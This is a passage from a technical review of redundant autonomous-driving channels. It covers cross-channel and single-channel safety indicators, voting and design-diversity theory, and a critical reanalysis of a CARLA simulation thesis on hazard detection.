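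Before measuring that distance, the software shifts one path so that both start at the same place. If channel A reports the car 2 m too far left and both channels plan to drive straight on, the shifted paths coincide and score 1. The shift removes the localization error from this score, so the position score has to detect it.

The shift can also reveal a difference. Suppose both channels want the car in the middle of the lane. B reports that the car is already there and plans to go straight, while A reports that it is 2 m too far left and plans to steer right. The two plans end at the same point on the map but 2 m apart after the shift, which gives a score of 1/3 and an alarm. The alarm is justified because the two plans would move the car differently.

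### The risk cross-check in the Daruma design

Different plans can both be safe. Suppose a large box lies in the road and channel A plans to pass it on the left, channel B on the right, with the paths 3 m apart beside the box. The path score is at most 1/4, which violates the limit, although either plan would avoid the box. (Averaging the two plans, on the other hand, would send the car straight into it.)

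Fu and colleagues use this kind of case to argue for checking consequences as well as agreement. Their design, called Daruma, collects the world model, object predictions, planned trajectory and traffic-rule assessments of every channel. It then tests each plan in each world model. Three channels give three plans and three world models, and therefore nine combinations:

| | World model of A | World model of B | World model of C |
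|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan of A** | own check | cross-check | cross-check |
| **Plan of B** | cross-check | own check | cross-check |
| **Plan of C** | cross-check | cross-check | own check |

Two channels give four combinations, two of which are cross-checks. In the box example, all four are collision-free, so the risk cross-check raises no alarm and the car can follow either plan.

Daruma leaves open how to calculate the risk. The Safety Shell, a related design by Hanselaar and colleagues, calculates it for every tenth of a second over the next three seconds:

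risk = Σ (probability of an adverse event × severity of that event)

The events can include collisions, leaving the lane, losing control and breaking a traffic rule. The severity of a collision with a person or a vehicle rises from 1 to 2 with impact speed. The limit for acceptable risk is 0.25, so a very slow collision reaches it at a probability of 25% and the most severe kind at 12.5%. Hanselaar and colleagues based this limit solely on the experimenter's own sense of unreasonable risk.

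The probabilities come partly from time to collision and from post-encroachment time, which measures how narrowly two road users miss each other. Suppose the car in A's plan reaches the crossing point after 3 seconds and, being 4.5 m long, clears it after 3.45 seconds. In B's world model, the cyclist is 20 m from that point and riding at 5 m/s, so they arrive after 4 seconds and the post-encroachment time is 0.55 seconds. If the cyclist were actually riding at 6 m/s, they would arrive after 3.3 seconds and hit the side of the car. A short post-encroachment time therefore counts as a risk even when no collision is predicted.

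In one of Hanselaar and colleagues' simulations, the cross-check finds a danger that the object count would miss. A pedestrian is about to step into the road. The first channel's world model places them far from the road, while the second channel's places them beside it and predicts that they will cross. Both world models contain one pedestrian, so the count score would be a perfect 1. When the software tests the first channel's plan in the second channel's world model, the risk passes the limit 1.8 seconds ahead. The arbitration logic also calculates the last safe intervention time, the latest moment at which an emergency response would still avoid the danger, so it does not have to react at once.

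The check can detect only the kinds of events it includes. Fu and colleagues point out that if one channel plans to stop at a red light and another plans to accelerate, the second plan may look preferable because it keeps the journey going. If the first channel also reports the red light, the software can count running it as a risk and give the second plan a low score. The version in Selva Kumar's thesis checks only for collisions with other objects, and it has no lane data, so it cannot detect that a plan leaves the road.

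Ignoring harmless differences can also hide early signs of a weakness. If A misses a parked bicycle far from the car's path, the risk cross-check correctly reports no danger, but the same weakness could cause A to miss a moving bicycle the next day. A similarity score can detect the first miss. Hanselaar and colleagues write that comparisons of world models are more sensitive to problems that are not yet dangerous, but also react strongly to insignificant differences. The early sign may justify many false alarms when a manufacturer reviews a month of driving, but usually not when the indicator is used to decide whether the car should brake.

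The cross-check can still provide data for a long-term indicator. The Safety Shell counts how many times in a recent period each channel's plan was not safe enough, and Hanselaar and colleagues suggest using that count as a safety performance indicator (SPI).

### Why two channels cannot settle who is wrong

A disagreement about the cyclist does not show which channel is wrong. Both may be wrong, for instance if the object is a pedestrian in a different place.

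Fu and colleagues suggest placing more confidence in a match between channels when it recurs over several updates. This helps a little by filtering out objects that flicker, but a channel can also report a ghost object steadily.

Patterns over many drives can reveal more if someone checks them against the truth. *Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification* (Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas, 2025) applied the object count score, the ego position score and the risk-based safety scores to two driving systems in simulation, TransFuser and LAV. The method found 87% of the scenarios that the simulation operator considered hazardous. It also showed that TransFuser was not detecting pedestrians.

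The operator judged that 48% of the hazards the method identified were unrealistic. These unrealistic hazards came from LAV, whose world model was too cautious. The disagreements pointed to a real defect in each channel, but a person who could see the simulated scene had to tell a missed pedestrian from an imaginary hazard.

A third channel allows a majority vote, which can work well for yes-or-no questions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that introduced the RSS distance rules, proposed treating a situation as safe if two of three sensing systems find it safe. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), voting prevents an error in one system from hiding a real object or triggering an emergency stop for an object that isn't there. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a similar rule. A channel that combines all the sensors normally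 drives the car, but the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory if checks based on at least two of the separate sensor channels find a safety violation.

Many driving decisions have more than two possible answers, so a vote among three channels may produce no majority. For example, one channel may propose turning left, another turning right and the third going straight. Mobileye (2024) gives the shape of the lane as a more important example, because three systems can draw three different lanes. Its solution has a primary system, a fallback system and a guardian that checks whether the primary's answer is valid. If it is, the car follows the primary, and otherwise it follows the fallback. The guardian's check is a yes-or-no question, much like the risk cross-check. According to Mobileye's slides, the method keeps the low error rate of a majority vote, but only if the systems fail independently.

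A vote can also pick the wrong answer. Fu and colleagues describe a child crossing in front of a car with three channels, red, green and blue. Red plans to stop, but green and blue plan to continue straight towards the child, so the vote favours driving on. The paper is inconsistent about whether blue detects the child, but this does not change the result of the vote.

The Safety Shell avoids this outcome by treating a plan as risky if *any* world model shows an unacceptable risk. The price is that a single ghost object can count against a safe plan. For a plan that drives through the junction, the two rules compare as follows:

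| What the three channels report | Any objection counts | Majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| One misses a real cyclist | Plan rejected | Plan rejected |
| Two miss a real cyclist | Plan rejected | Plan accepted, wrongly |
| All three miss a real cyclist | Plan accepted, wrongly | Plan accepted, wrongly |
| One reports a ghost cyclist | Plan rejected, wrongly | Plan accepted |
| Two report the same ghost cyclist | Plan rejected, wrongly | Plan rejected, wrongly |

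Which rule is better depends on whether missed objects or false detections are more common, and on how harmful a needless stop is. Such a stop may only annoy the passengers in slow city traffic, but it is dangerous in the fast lane of a highway.

### Channels that disagree by design

Some disagreements between channels involve no failure. LAV detects objects on every side of the car, but the version of TransFuser in Selva Kumar's tests cannot detect anything behind the car. Whenever another vehicle follows the car, LAV reports one more object than TransFuser and the count score dips. The thesis uses this dip as one clue that the car is being tailgated.

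Plans can differ by design as well. LAV normally plans further ahead than TransFuser, and Selva Kumar accounted for this when setting the limits for trajectory similarity. Hanselaar and colleagues gave the third channel in their simulations a top speed of 50 km/h. On a road where the other channels plan to drive at 90 km/h, the third channel's plan would fall 11 m behind theirs in the first second, and every similarity score for the trajectory would signal a problem.

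An engineer can remove some of these alarms by comparing channels only where both are meant to work. Fu and colleagues took this approach in their simulations by not counting objects outside the field of view of openpilot, a camera-based system, as openpilot's misses. However, this leaves a region with no cross-channel check. If TransFuser has no rear view and LAV misses a motorcycle behind the car, neither world model contains the motorcycle, and the comparison cannot reveal the error.

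Choosing channels involves a trade-off, because channels that differ more are more likely to expose each other's failures but also disagree more often when nothing is wrong.

### The cyclist at the junction

The table applies these indicators to the car with two channels, assuming that both channels also track three other cars accurately. In the middle column, B reports a cyclist that does not exist.

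| Indicator | A misses a real cyclist | B reports a ghost cyclist | Both miss a real cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego position and heading | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Object count | 0.5, no limit set | 0.5, no limit set | 1 |
| Position, heading, area and predicted path of objects | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Planned trajectory, point by point | 0.36, alarm | 0.36, alarm | close to 1 |
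| Planned path, as a whole | 0.1, alarm | 0.1, alarm | close to 1 |
| A's plan in B's world model | collision, alarm | collision, alarm | no collision |
| B's plan in A's world model | no collision | no collision | no collision |

The first two columns are identical, so the indicators do not distinguish a missed cyclist from a ghost. This matters less for arbitration, because B's plan to brake is collision-free in both world models and the car can follow it without knowing which channel is right. If the cyclist is a ghost, the car brakes unnecessarily. Counting A's missed objects does require the distinction, so the recording must be examined more closely.

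No indicator raises an alarm in the last column. This happened in one of Selva Kumar's simulated drives, when LAV and TransFuser both missed the same bicycle in a town at twilight in moderate rain.

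## What combining the two kinds adds in theory

When LAV and TransFuser both missed the same bicycle, comparing them could not reveal the error. A single-channel indicator might have detected it if the bicycle had repeatedly appeared and disappeared in a channel's world model. Which failures the two kinds of indicator can detect together depends on whether the failure affects one channel or all of them, and on whether the error varies over time.

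### Four classes of failure

| Class of failure | Example at the junction | Single-channel indicators | Cross-channel indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying, in one channel | A keeps losing the cyclist, B tracks them | detect | detect |
| Steady, in one channel | A never registers the cyclist, B does | miss | detect |
| Varying, shared | A and B lose the cyclist at the same moments | detect | miss |
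| Steady, shared | neither channel ever registers the cyclist | miss | miss |

This pattern arises because most single-channel indicators compare a channel with its own past and so can only detect a change, while cross-channel indicators can only detect a difference between channels. Reasoning from system design, Hanselaar and colleagues likewise conclude that a second world model reveals an error in the first only if it does not contain the same error at the same time.

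The table simplifies in both directions. Some failures marked "detect" go undetected, because an indicator responds only when the error crosses a limit and affects something it measures. A steady 50 cm offset between the channels and a plan that drifts by 3 cm at each update both stay within Selva Kumar's limits, and none of the thesis's metrics compares drivable space.

Some failures marked "miss" can still be detected. If a planner keeps planning a path through a cyclist who is in its own world model, the channel's own collision test catches the error even though the channel's output doesn't vary. Shared failures may also start at slightly different times. If A and B lose the cyclist a few tenths of a second apart, they disagree during that interval.

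Two copies of the same software can avoid failing together if they run slightly out of step. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem machines, which ran two copies this way. The arrangement tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software, because many of them depended on a momentary state that only one copy was in. Two similar driving channels could also fail at slightly different moments, although the 82% figure can't be applied to failures such as missed cyclists.

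### How much more the combination detects

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 failures consist of 400 varying and 400 steady failures in one channel, plus 100 varying and 100 steady failures in both. If the table held exactly, single-channel indicators would detect the 500 varying failures, and cross-channel indicators would detect the 800 that affect only one channel. Together, they would detect 900, missing only the 100 steady failures in both channels. If the system counted an alarm only when both kinds fired, it would detect only the 400 varying failures in one channel.

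The gain depends on the mix of failures. In every row below, single-channel indicators detect 500 failures and cross-channel indicators detect 800, yet the combined results differ:

| Varying, one channel | Steady, one channel | Varying, shared | Steady, shared | Either kind fires | Both kinds fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 400 |
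| 450 | 350 | 50 | 150 | 850 | 450 |
| 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 500 |

The recall of each kind therefore only sets limits on the recall of the combination. If one indicator detects a share a of all failures and another detects a share b, then

max(a, b) ≤ share detected when either fires ≤ min(1, a + b)

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share detected when both fire ≤ min(a, b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the first share lies between 80% and 100%, and the second between 30% and 50%. The top and bottom rows of the table reach these limits. The bounds hold for any two indicators, whatever they measure.

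Multiplying the miss rates gives the correct combined detection rate, 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, for the second row, where half of the failures are steady whether or not they are shared. The same calculation overestimates detection for the two rows below it, where shared failures are more often steady. Those rows may be closer to reality, since an outdated map used by both channels would cause an error that is both shared and steady.

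### False alarms add up too

The same bounds apply to false alarms. Suppose that, on the same invented drives, the single-channel indicators raise 300 false alarms and the cross-channel indicators raise 500. Accepting an alarm from either kind gives between 500 and 800 false alarms, and requiring both gives between 0 and 300. What matters is how often the false alarms coincide:

| Rule | Precision if false alarms never coincide | Precision if they overlap as much as possible |
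|---|---|---|
| Single-channel alone | 500/800 = 63% | 63% |
| Cross-channel alone | 800/1,300 = 62% | 62% |
| Either fires | 900/1,700 = 53% | 900/1,400 = 64% |
| Both fire | 400/400 = 100% | 400/700 = 57% |

Requiring both kinds of indicator to fire usually raises precision but lowers recall. In the last column it lowers both, because one harmless event sets off both kinds. A sharp turn could do this if it made one channel's successive plans differ and also made the two channels' plans differ from each other.

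Adding indicators makes false alarms more frequent. The thesis sets twelve limits. If each limit independently caused a false alarm on 1% of uneventful kilometres, about 11% of those kilometres would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

Acting on an alarm from either kind of indicator makes sense where stopping is safe. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* (Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky) describes nuclear plants in which any one of several different channels can trigger a shutdown. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if their results differed.

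A car on a highway has no equally safe response. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) modelled the effects of needless disagreement there in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*. In one of their designs, three channels vote, and if there is no majority, the car attempts an emergency stop, which succeeds 85% of the time. Each channel fails about once in 100,000 hours.

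When correct channels disagreed once in 10,000 hours, this configuration was the least safe of all over the operating times examined. When they disagreed once in a million hours, it was among the safest, at least early on. The failure rates were preliminary estimates, so the comparison is more informative than the exact numbers. It shows that a false alarm can be dangerous if it triggers a risky manoeuvre.

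A system can also weigh the alarms instead of responding to either one or requiring both. In Daruma, Fu and colleagues combine the cross-channel results with ordinary fault detection in a component called safety fusion, which gives each channel a safety score. Single-channel indicators could help identify which channel is wrong. If the channels disagree about the cyclist and A's detections keep flickering, A is more likely to be wrong. But these indicators can also mislead, because if A misses the cyclist and B brakes hard to avoid them, B gets the worse smoothness score.

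### Why channels fail together more often than chance predicts

In the invented example, a fifth of the failures are shared. That may look pessimistic for two good channels, because if each independently missed 1% of cyclists, both would miss the same cyclist only 0.01% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why this calculation is usually wrong. They studied programs that separate teams write for the same task and gave each input a difficulty, θ, which is the probability that a newly written program for the task fails on that input. For driving, θ can stand for the chance that a newly developed channel misses the cyclist in a particular scene.

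In any one scene, two separately developed channels both fail with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all scenes gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the probability that both channels fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between scenes, and it is never negative. So on average, two channels fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the two rates are equal only if every scene is equally difficult.

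Suppose two channels never miss a cyclist in 90% of scenes, but each has a 10% chance of missing one in the other 10%, say in rain at dusk. Each channel then misses 1% on average. If their misses are independent within each kind of scene, both miss the cyclist in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of scenes. That is ten times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent overall. The difference of 0.09 percentage points equals the variance of the miss probability across scenes.

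The channels in this example fail together because they face the same hard scenes, not because anything passes between them. If A misses a cyclist, the scene must be hard, so the chance that B also misses the cyclist is 10% rather than 1%.

Adding channels also helps less than it would if the channels failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs made failures about 100 times rarer, but with independent failures the improvement would have been more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs took seventeen programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

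Adding voters can even do harm. If 60% of possible programs fail on some input, a larger vote makes it more likely that the failing programs form the majority. In driving, this would happen in a scene so hard that most detectors miss the cyclist and outvote the one that does not.

Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the model predicts the average behaviour of randomly chosen pairs of programs, not the behaviour of a specific pair. Two particular channels might have no hard scenes in common. They might also do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes the channels were developed separately, but many share maps, training data or suppliers.

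Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs that teams deliberately build in different ways. Each method then has its own difficulty for each scene, θA or θB, and

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to struggle in the same scenes and negative if one tends to do well where the other struggles. Suppose again that each channel misses 10% of cyclists in a tenth of scenes, but that the hard scenes may differ between the channels:

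| Share of A's hard scenes that are also hard for B | Both miss the cyclist | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 10 times as often |
| Half | 0.05% | 5 times as often |
| A tenth | 0.01% | the same |
| None | 0% | never |

The theoretical case for giving channels different sensors is that they should struggle in partly different scenes. Fu and colleagues note that cameras are the better choice in clear weather and radar in rain. But a cyclist behind a parked van is hard for both, and only measurements of real detectors can show how far their errors overlap.

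Deliberate differences between channels do not protect against a mistake in the requirements that every team receives. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software on its 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch such mistakes. In a car, a missing requirement to handle cyclists who ride against the traffic could cause a steady failure shared by all the channels, however different they are.

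### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A separate program that had already passed several million tests supplied the correct answers.

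Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 126 tests with multiple failures, so the actual number was about ten times as high. It was 100.5 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

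Some of the shared mistakes were simple gaps in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0° or 180° if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180° case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the program was small, the testing inadequate and the development process too casual. They also reported a different result from their own experiment with six programs. Of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

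In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that testing independence means checking whether programs fail on the same input, not counting identical faults. In their experiment, quite different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, had made programs fail together. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for this.

Their strongest evidence was a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. The experiment used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part.

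Differences in code are therefore weak evidence that two driving channels will fail separately. Both could miss the same cyclist, one because the radar reflection is faint and the other because a lamp post hides half the bicycle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap extra versions written by language models have revived experiments with the method. The same caution applies to these versions.

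Extra channels still reduced the failure rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment by a factor of about 17, from 0.07% of tests for individual programs to 0.004% for groups of three. The experiment's tenfold excess of joint failures does not carry over to cars, because these were short programs for a geometry problem rather than perception systems. The experiment does support the model's main prediction, that separate development alone does not make failures independent.

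### Does one kind make the other redundant?

In the invented example, single-channel indicators add only 100 detections to the 800 from cross-channel indicators, and in the bottom row of the table of mixes they add none. If the comparison between channels is good enough and nearly all shared failures are steady, single-channel indicators add little or nothing to the number of failures detected.

The channels agree on the other 100, so a better comparison cannot detect them. Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect more shared failures than a simple calculation suggests. Single-channel indicators matter more as the channels become more alike, and they also keep working when the second channel has crashed or is switched off.

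The reverse claim, that good single-channel indicators are enough, is much weaker, because without cross-channel indicators the 400 steady failures in one channel would go undetected. These include every case in which A never registers the cyclist and B does.

There is a partial exception if A has several sensors. Suppose its radar detects the cyclist, its camera does not, and the software drops the cyclist when it merges their data. An indicator that compares the sensors before the merge could detect the conflict using only A's data. This indicator is single-channel by definition, but it works like a cross-channel one, and it also fails if both sensors miss the cyclist. Research on the diagnosability of perception systems (which faults a set of consistency checks can identify) treats comparisons within a channel and between channels alike.

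Neither kind of indicator detects the 100 steady shared failures, but changing the channels can make some of them detectable. If new sensors let B detect the cyclist in half of those cases, 50 failures would become steady failures in A alone. The existing cross-channel indicators would then detect them, raising the total number of detected failures from 900 to 950.

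## The simulation study that ran both kinds together

How much the two kinds of indicator detect together depends on how often their alarms overlap, which has to be measured. Fu and colleagues left testing cross-channel analysis, in simulation and on the road, for future work. Selva Kumar took up the simulation part in a thesis completed in June 2024. He computed both kinds of indicator on the same drives and combined some of them to recognize three hazards.

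### Six drives in wet weather

The roads, traffic and sensor data came from CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. The two channels were LAV and TransFuser, both of which learned to drive from data. LAV learned from the behaviour of all the vehicles around the car as well as the car's own, and TransFuser merges camera images with lidar. NXP's Daruma software chose which channel drove the car.

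Selva Kumar used one route in each of six simulated towns from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark. The last two columns show the total counts from the thesis's route tables.

| Route | Conditions | Distance | Recorded time | Hazards | Threshold violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy rain, noon | 732 m | 0.60 h | 16 | 49 |
| 2 | Heavy rain, sunset | 973 m | 1.23 h | 25 | 89 |
| 3 | Moderate rain, twilight | 1,748 m | 1.91 h | 21 | 93 |
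| 4 | Light rain, night | 1,862 m | 1.51 h | 27 | 157 |
| 5 | Moderate rain, morning | 1,071 m | 1.11 h | 17 | 127 |
| 6 | Wet road, dawn | 1,859 m | 1.59 h | 13 | 109 |

The drives total 8.24 km in about 8 hours, or roughly 1 km/h, which is slower than walking. The speed is about the same on every route, so the times are probably how long the computer took to run the simulation. That makes rates per hour meaningless, but rates per kilometre are still usable. None of the drives was on a dry road.

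The software replayed each recording, computed the indicators and merged each prolonged alarm into a single alarm. Selva Kumar also watched the recordings on two screens. One showed the simulated street and the other a merged world model, with LAV's objects in red boxes and TransFuser's in green. The hazards Selva Kumar saw in the merged world model became the reference for scoring the software.

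The thesis calls LAV and TransFuser "real-world" software, but *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) describes both as systems developed with CARLA. They were therefore driving in a familiar environment, and they may share blind spots because both learned in the same simulator.

### Rules for three hazards

The simplest rule detects inconsistent position, where the channels' estimates of the car's location jump about relative to each other. It raises an alarm when the moving variance of the position score crosses its limit, so it uses only a cross-channel indicator.

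The other two hazards are tailgating, where the ego vehicle follows another vehicle too closely, and being tailgated, where another vehicle does the same to it. Each rule has three conditions, and all three must hold:

| Condition | Tailgating | Being tailgated |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between object count score and object position score | over 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Safety score | 0.8 or more | below 0.8 |
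| Smoothness of the planned path | at least 0.7 but below 0.9 | 0.8 or more |

The first condition is cross-channel. The safety score comes from testing plans for collisions in both channels' world models, and smoothness is single-channel.

The rule for detecting that the car is being tailgated relies on TransFuser's lack of a rear view. This lowers the count score, while the objects that both channels see still match in position. One passage of the thesis swaps the two channels' abilities. The safety score falls because the following vehicle's predicted path runs into the car. The planned path stays smooth because the car itself has no reason to brake.

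With the printed values, however, a single follower cannot trigger this rule. One extra object gives a count score of 0.5, and the position score cannot exceed 1, so the difference cannot exceed the threshold of 0.5. With two extra objects, the count score is 1/3, and the rule triggers only if the position score is above 0.83, meaning that matched objects typically lie within 20 cm of each other. The thesis gives the 0.5 threshold as an example, so the software may have used a lower value. Otherwise, disagreements about other objects must have helped trigger the rule.

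A related weakness is that the tailgating rule can detect tailgating only when the channels also disagree about something. If both channels detect the vehicle ahead and agree about everything else, the count and position scores are both close to 1, and the rule does not trigger however close the car gets.

### How many hazards the software found

| Hazard | Seen in simulator | Seen in merged world model | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
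|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being tailgated | 57 | 73 | 69 | 4 | 6 | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| Inconsistent position | – | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 81.0% |
| Tailgating | 23 | 25 | 18 | 7 | 10 | 64.3% | 72.0% |
| All three | – | 119 | 104 | 15 | 16 | 86.7% | 87.4% |

Selva Kumar reports an average precision of 85.43% and an average recall of 82.39% across three types of hazard, though the three recalls actually average 82.49%. These averages count each type equally, however often it occurred. The last row of the table pools all the events, which gives 104/120 for precision and 104/119 for recall. The pooled recall is higher because 73 of the 119 hazard events were cases of being tailgated, which the software recognized best.

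The perfect precision for inconsistent position is based on only 17 alarms. A detector whose alarms were wrong one time in six would have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. The reference for this hazard is also weak, because the thesis has no count from the simulator. The thesis describes one missed case as a fluctuation in the position score that came close to the limit, which suggests that the human reviewer and the software were judging the same signal.

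Tailgating was the hardest hazard to recognize. Several of the ten false tailgating alarms came at red lights, and one came from an oncoming vehicle during a turn. Two others involved a pedestrian or another object crossing in front of the car. The thesis counts those two as false because the car was not following a vehicle, but a manufacturer might still want to see them.

The thesis's explanation of the missed cases contradicts its own rule. It says the software missed tailgating on the first two routes because the vehicle ahead was far away, so the safety score did not fall below its limit. But the rule requires a high safety score, so a distant vehicle should have helped satisfy it. The thesis also attributes false alarms to a falling safety score, which contradicts the rule in the same way. Either the software used a different rule from the printed one or these explanations are wrong.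 In both cases, the tailgating results are a poor guide to how well the printed rule works.

### Hazards that existed only in the channels' data

Selva Kumar found that the car was tailgated 57 times in the simulator but 73 times in the merged world model. On the first route, the channels mistook dustbins and other stationary objects on the pavement for moving objects whose predicted paths seemed to follow the car. The results count an alarm about one of these false followers as correct because the follower appears in the merged world model.

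This is a reasonable way to test whether the rules interpret the channels' data properly, but it overstates how many alarms correspond to a real danger. The thesis mentions one tailgating vehicle on route 3 that was in the simulator but missing from the merged world model. That leaves at most 56 real tailgating events. The software raised 75 tailgating alarms, so no more than 75% of them could have matched real events in the simulator, compared with the reported 92%.

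The choice of reference affects recall too. If neither channel detects a vehicle, the merged world model omits that vehicle, and the software's failure to report it does not count as a miss. The reported recall therefore leaves out hazards hidden by a shared failure. CARLA records every simulated object, so the study could have used a stricter reference.

The limits are another reason for caution. Selva Kumar tuned them by hand on the same two channels in the same simulator and does not describe reserving any routes for the final test, so they may fit peculiarities of these drives. Setting the limits on three towns and testing them on the other three would have shown how well they work in new towns, at least within CARLA.

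### Threshold violations and their causes

The thesis also counts how often each indicator crossed its limit. For three indicators, the total in its summary is higher than the sum of the counts in its six route tables.

| Indicator | Kind | Sum of route tables | Summary | Cause given in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of past motion | Single | 72 | 92 | Tailgating, red lights, turns |
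| Smoothness of planned path | Single | 79 | 79 | Tailgating, red lights, turns |
| Consistency of successive plans | Single | 51 | 51 | Red lights (LAV), turns (TransFuser) |
| Prediction validation | Single | 56 | 56 | Objects leaving view |
| Ego position | Cross | 64 | 64 | Inconsistent localization |
| Ego heading | Cross | 1 | 1 | – |
| Ego planned trajectory, point by point | Cross | 41 | 43 | Red lights |
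| Ego planned path, as a whole | Cross | 68 | 68 | Red lights, turns |
| Object count | Cross | 60 | 60 | Pavement objects taken for obstacles |
| Object position | Cross | 41 | 41 | Many objects near the car |
| Object heading | Cross | 4 | 4 | – |
| Object area | Cross | 0 | 0 | – |
| Object predicted path | Cross | 87 | 91 | Many objects, small errors |

The route tables list 258 single-channel and 366 cross-channel violations, a total of 624 in 8.24 km, or an average of one every 13 metres. Object count and smoothness of past motion have no published limit, so it is unclear what counted as a violation for them. The thesis repeats the same wording for each indicator's causes on all six routes, so these are general descriptions rather than the result of investigating each violation.

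Some of the red-light violations revealed a real weakness in TransFuser. Unlike LAV, it could not recognize when it had to stop, and it kept planning to drive on while the car waited at the light. Comparing the planned trajectories exposed this failure, which TransFuser's own smoothness and consistency scores could easily have missed.

The results for turns are more ambiguous because the two channels often planned slightly different paths, and Selva Kumar does not say how many of those differences were dangerous.

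Red lights and turns set off both kinds of indicator. Braking for a light lowers the smoothness score and can change LAV's plan from one moment to the next, while trajectory similarity falls because TransFuser still plans to continue. Requiring an alarm from both kinds would therefore not filter out all routine stops and turns. The thesis does not report how often the alarms coincided, so we cannot tell from its totals how much requiring both would improve precision.

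The channels' ego positions were too far apart 64 times, but the rule for inconsistent position, which looks for jumps, raised only 17 alarms. On route 6 there were 18 position violations and two such alarms. This would be expected if many of the gaps between channels were fairly steady.

Objects on the pavement caused many of the count violations, and it was not always clear which channel had made the mistake. For the night route, the thesis does not settle the question. One passage says that TransFuser reported objects at the roadside and LAV did not, while a caption and a later passage attribute the false detections to LAV.

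Object area had no violations. This shows only that the two channels agreed to within a loose limit, though Selva Kumar takes it as evidence that both estimate size reliably. The one violation listed for ego heading may be in the wrong row, because its description is about another object's heading.

### A bicycle, a collision and a car off the road

The bicycle that both channels missed was on route 3. Selva Kumar acknowledges that the software cannot identify hazards that both channels miss, and adds that it would identify a narrower range of hazards if the channels were very similar.

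The collision happened at night on route 4, when the car hit an object in front of it. Afterwards, most indicators barely changed. Only the safety scores and the object count kept changing, the latter because other vehicles were passing. Both channels kept planning paths and trying to drive on.

It makes sense that the indicators recorded no violations once the car had stopped. A stationary car has no acceleration or jerk, and a channel that keeps proposing the same path is perfectly consistent. Selva Kumar presents the case as a success for monitoring, because the unusually stable scores prompted a closer look. But a person had to discover the crash, and software that only counted violations would have missed it. Selva Kumar doesn't say whether any indicator gave a warning before the impact.

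The paper says that route 4 had few detections because of the collision. Its tables contradict this, since route 4 had the most hazards (27) and threshold violations (157) of the six routes. Many of these may have occurred before the crash.

On route 6, the car left the road and got stuck. Most indicators were again stable, but the cross-channel path score dipped repeatedly as the channels failed to find a way out. This is the study's clearest case of a cross-channel indicator responding when the single-channel ones did not. However, the score reflected only the disagreement about the path. Daruma had no lane data, so it did not detect that the car had left the road.

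A simple single-channel check could have caught both incidents by flagging when a channel plans to move forward but the car stays still. In its background chapter, the thesis lists the deviation between planned and actual motion as an example of a safety performance indicator, but none of its thirteen metrics measures it.

Comparing plans also revealed disagreements that comparing only objects would have missed. In some scenes from the night route, the objects seemed to be in the same places in both world models, yet the channels proposed conflicting paths.

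### Computing cost

Selva Kumar set a limit of 25 ms per update so that the indicators would not delay arbitration. On an NXP automotive processor, the indicators and hazard rules took about 15 ms on average. The slowest update took 26.4 ms, and no more than 0.03% of updates on any route exceeded the limit.

The two smoothness scores took about 3.2 ms. Comparing the channels' positions, headings, object counts and areas took between 0.6 and 1.9 ms on average, depending on the route, with peaks when there were about five or more objects. Calculations with planned and predicted paths took the remaining 10.5 ms. That group contains indicators of both kinds, so the results do not show how much time each kind took.

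The software had a processor core to itself, top priority and full clock speed, so it might run more slowly on a computer with other work to do. Adding a third channel would increase the single-channel calculations by half and triple the cross-channel comparisons, since there would be three pairs of channels to compare instead of one.

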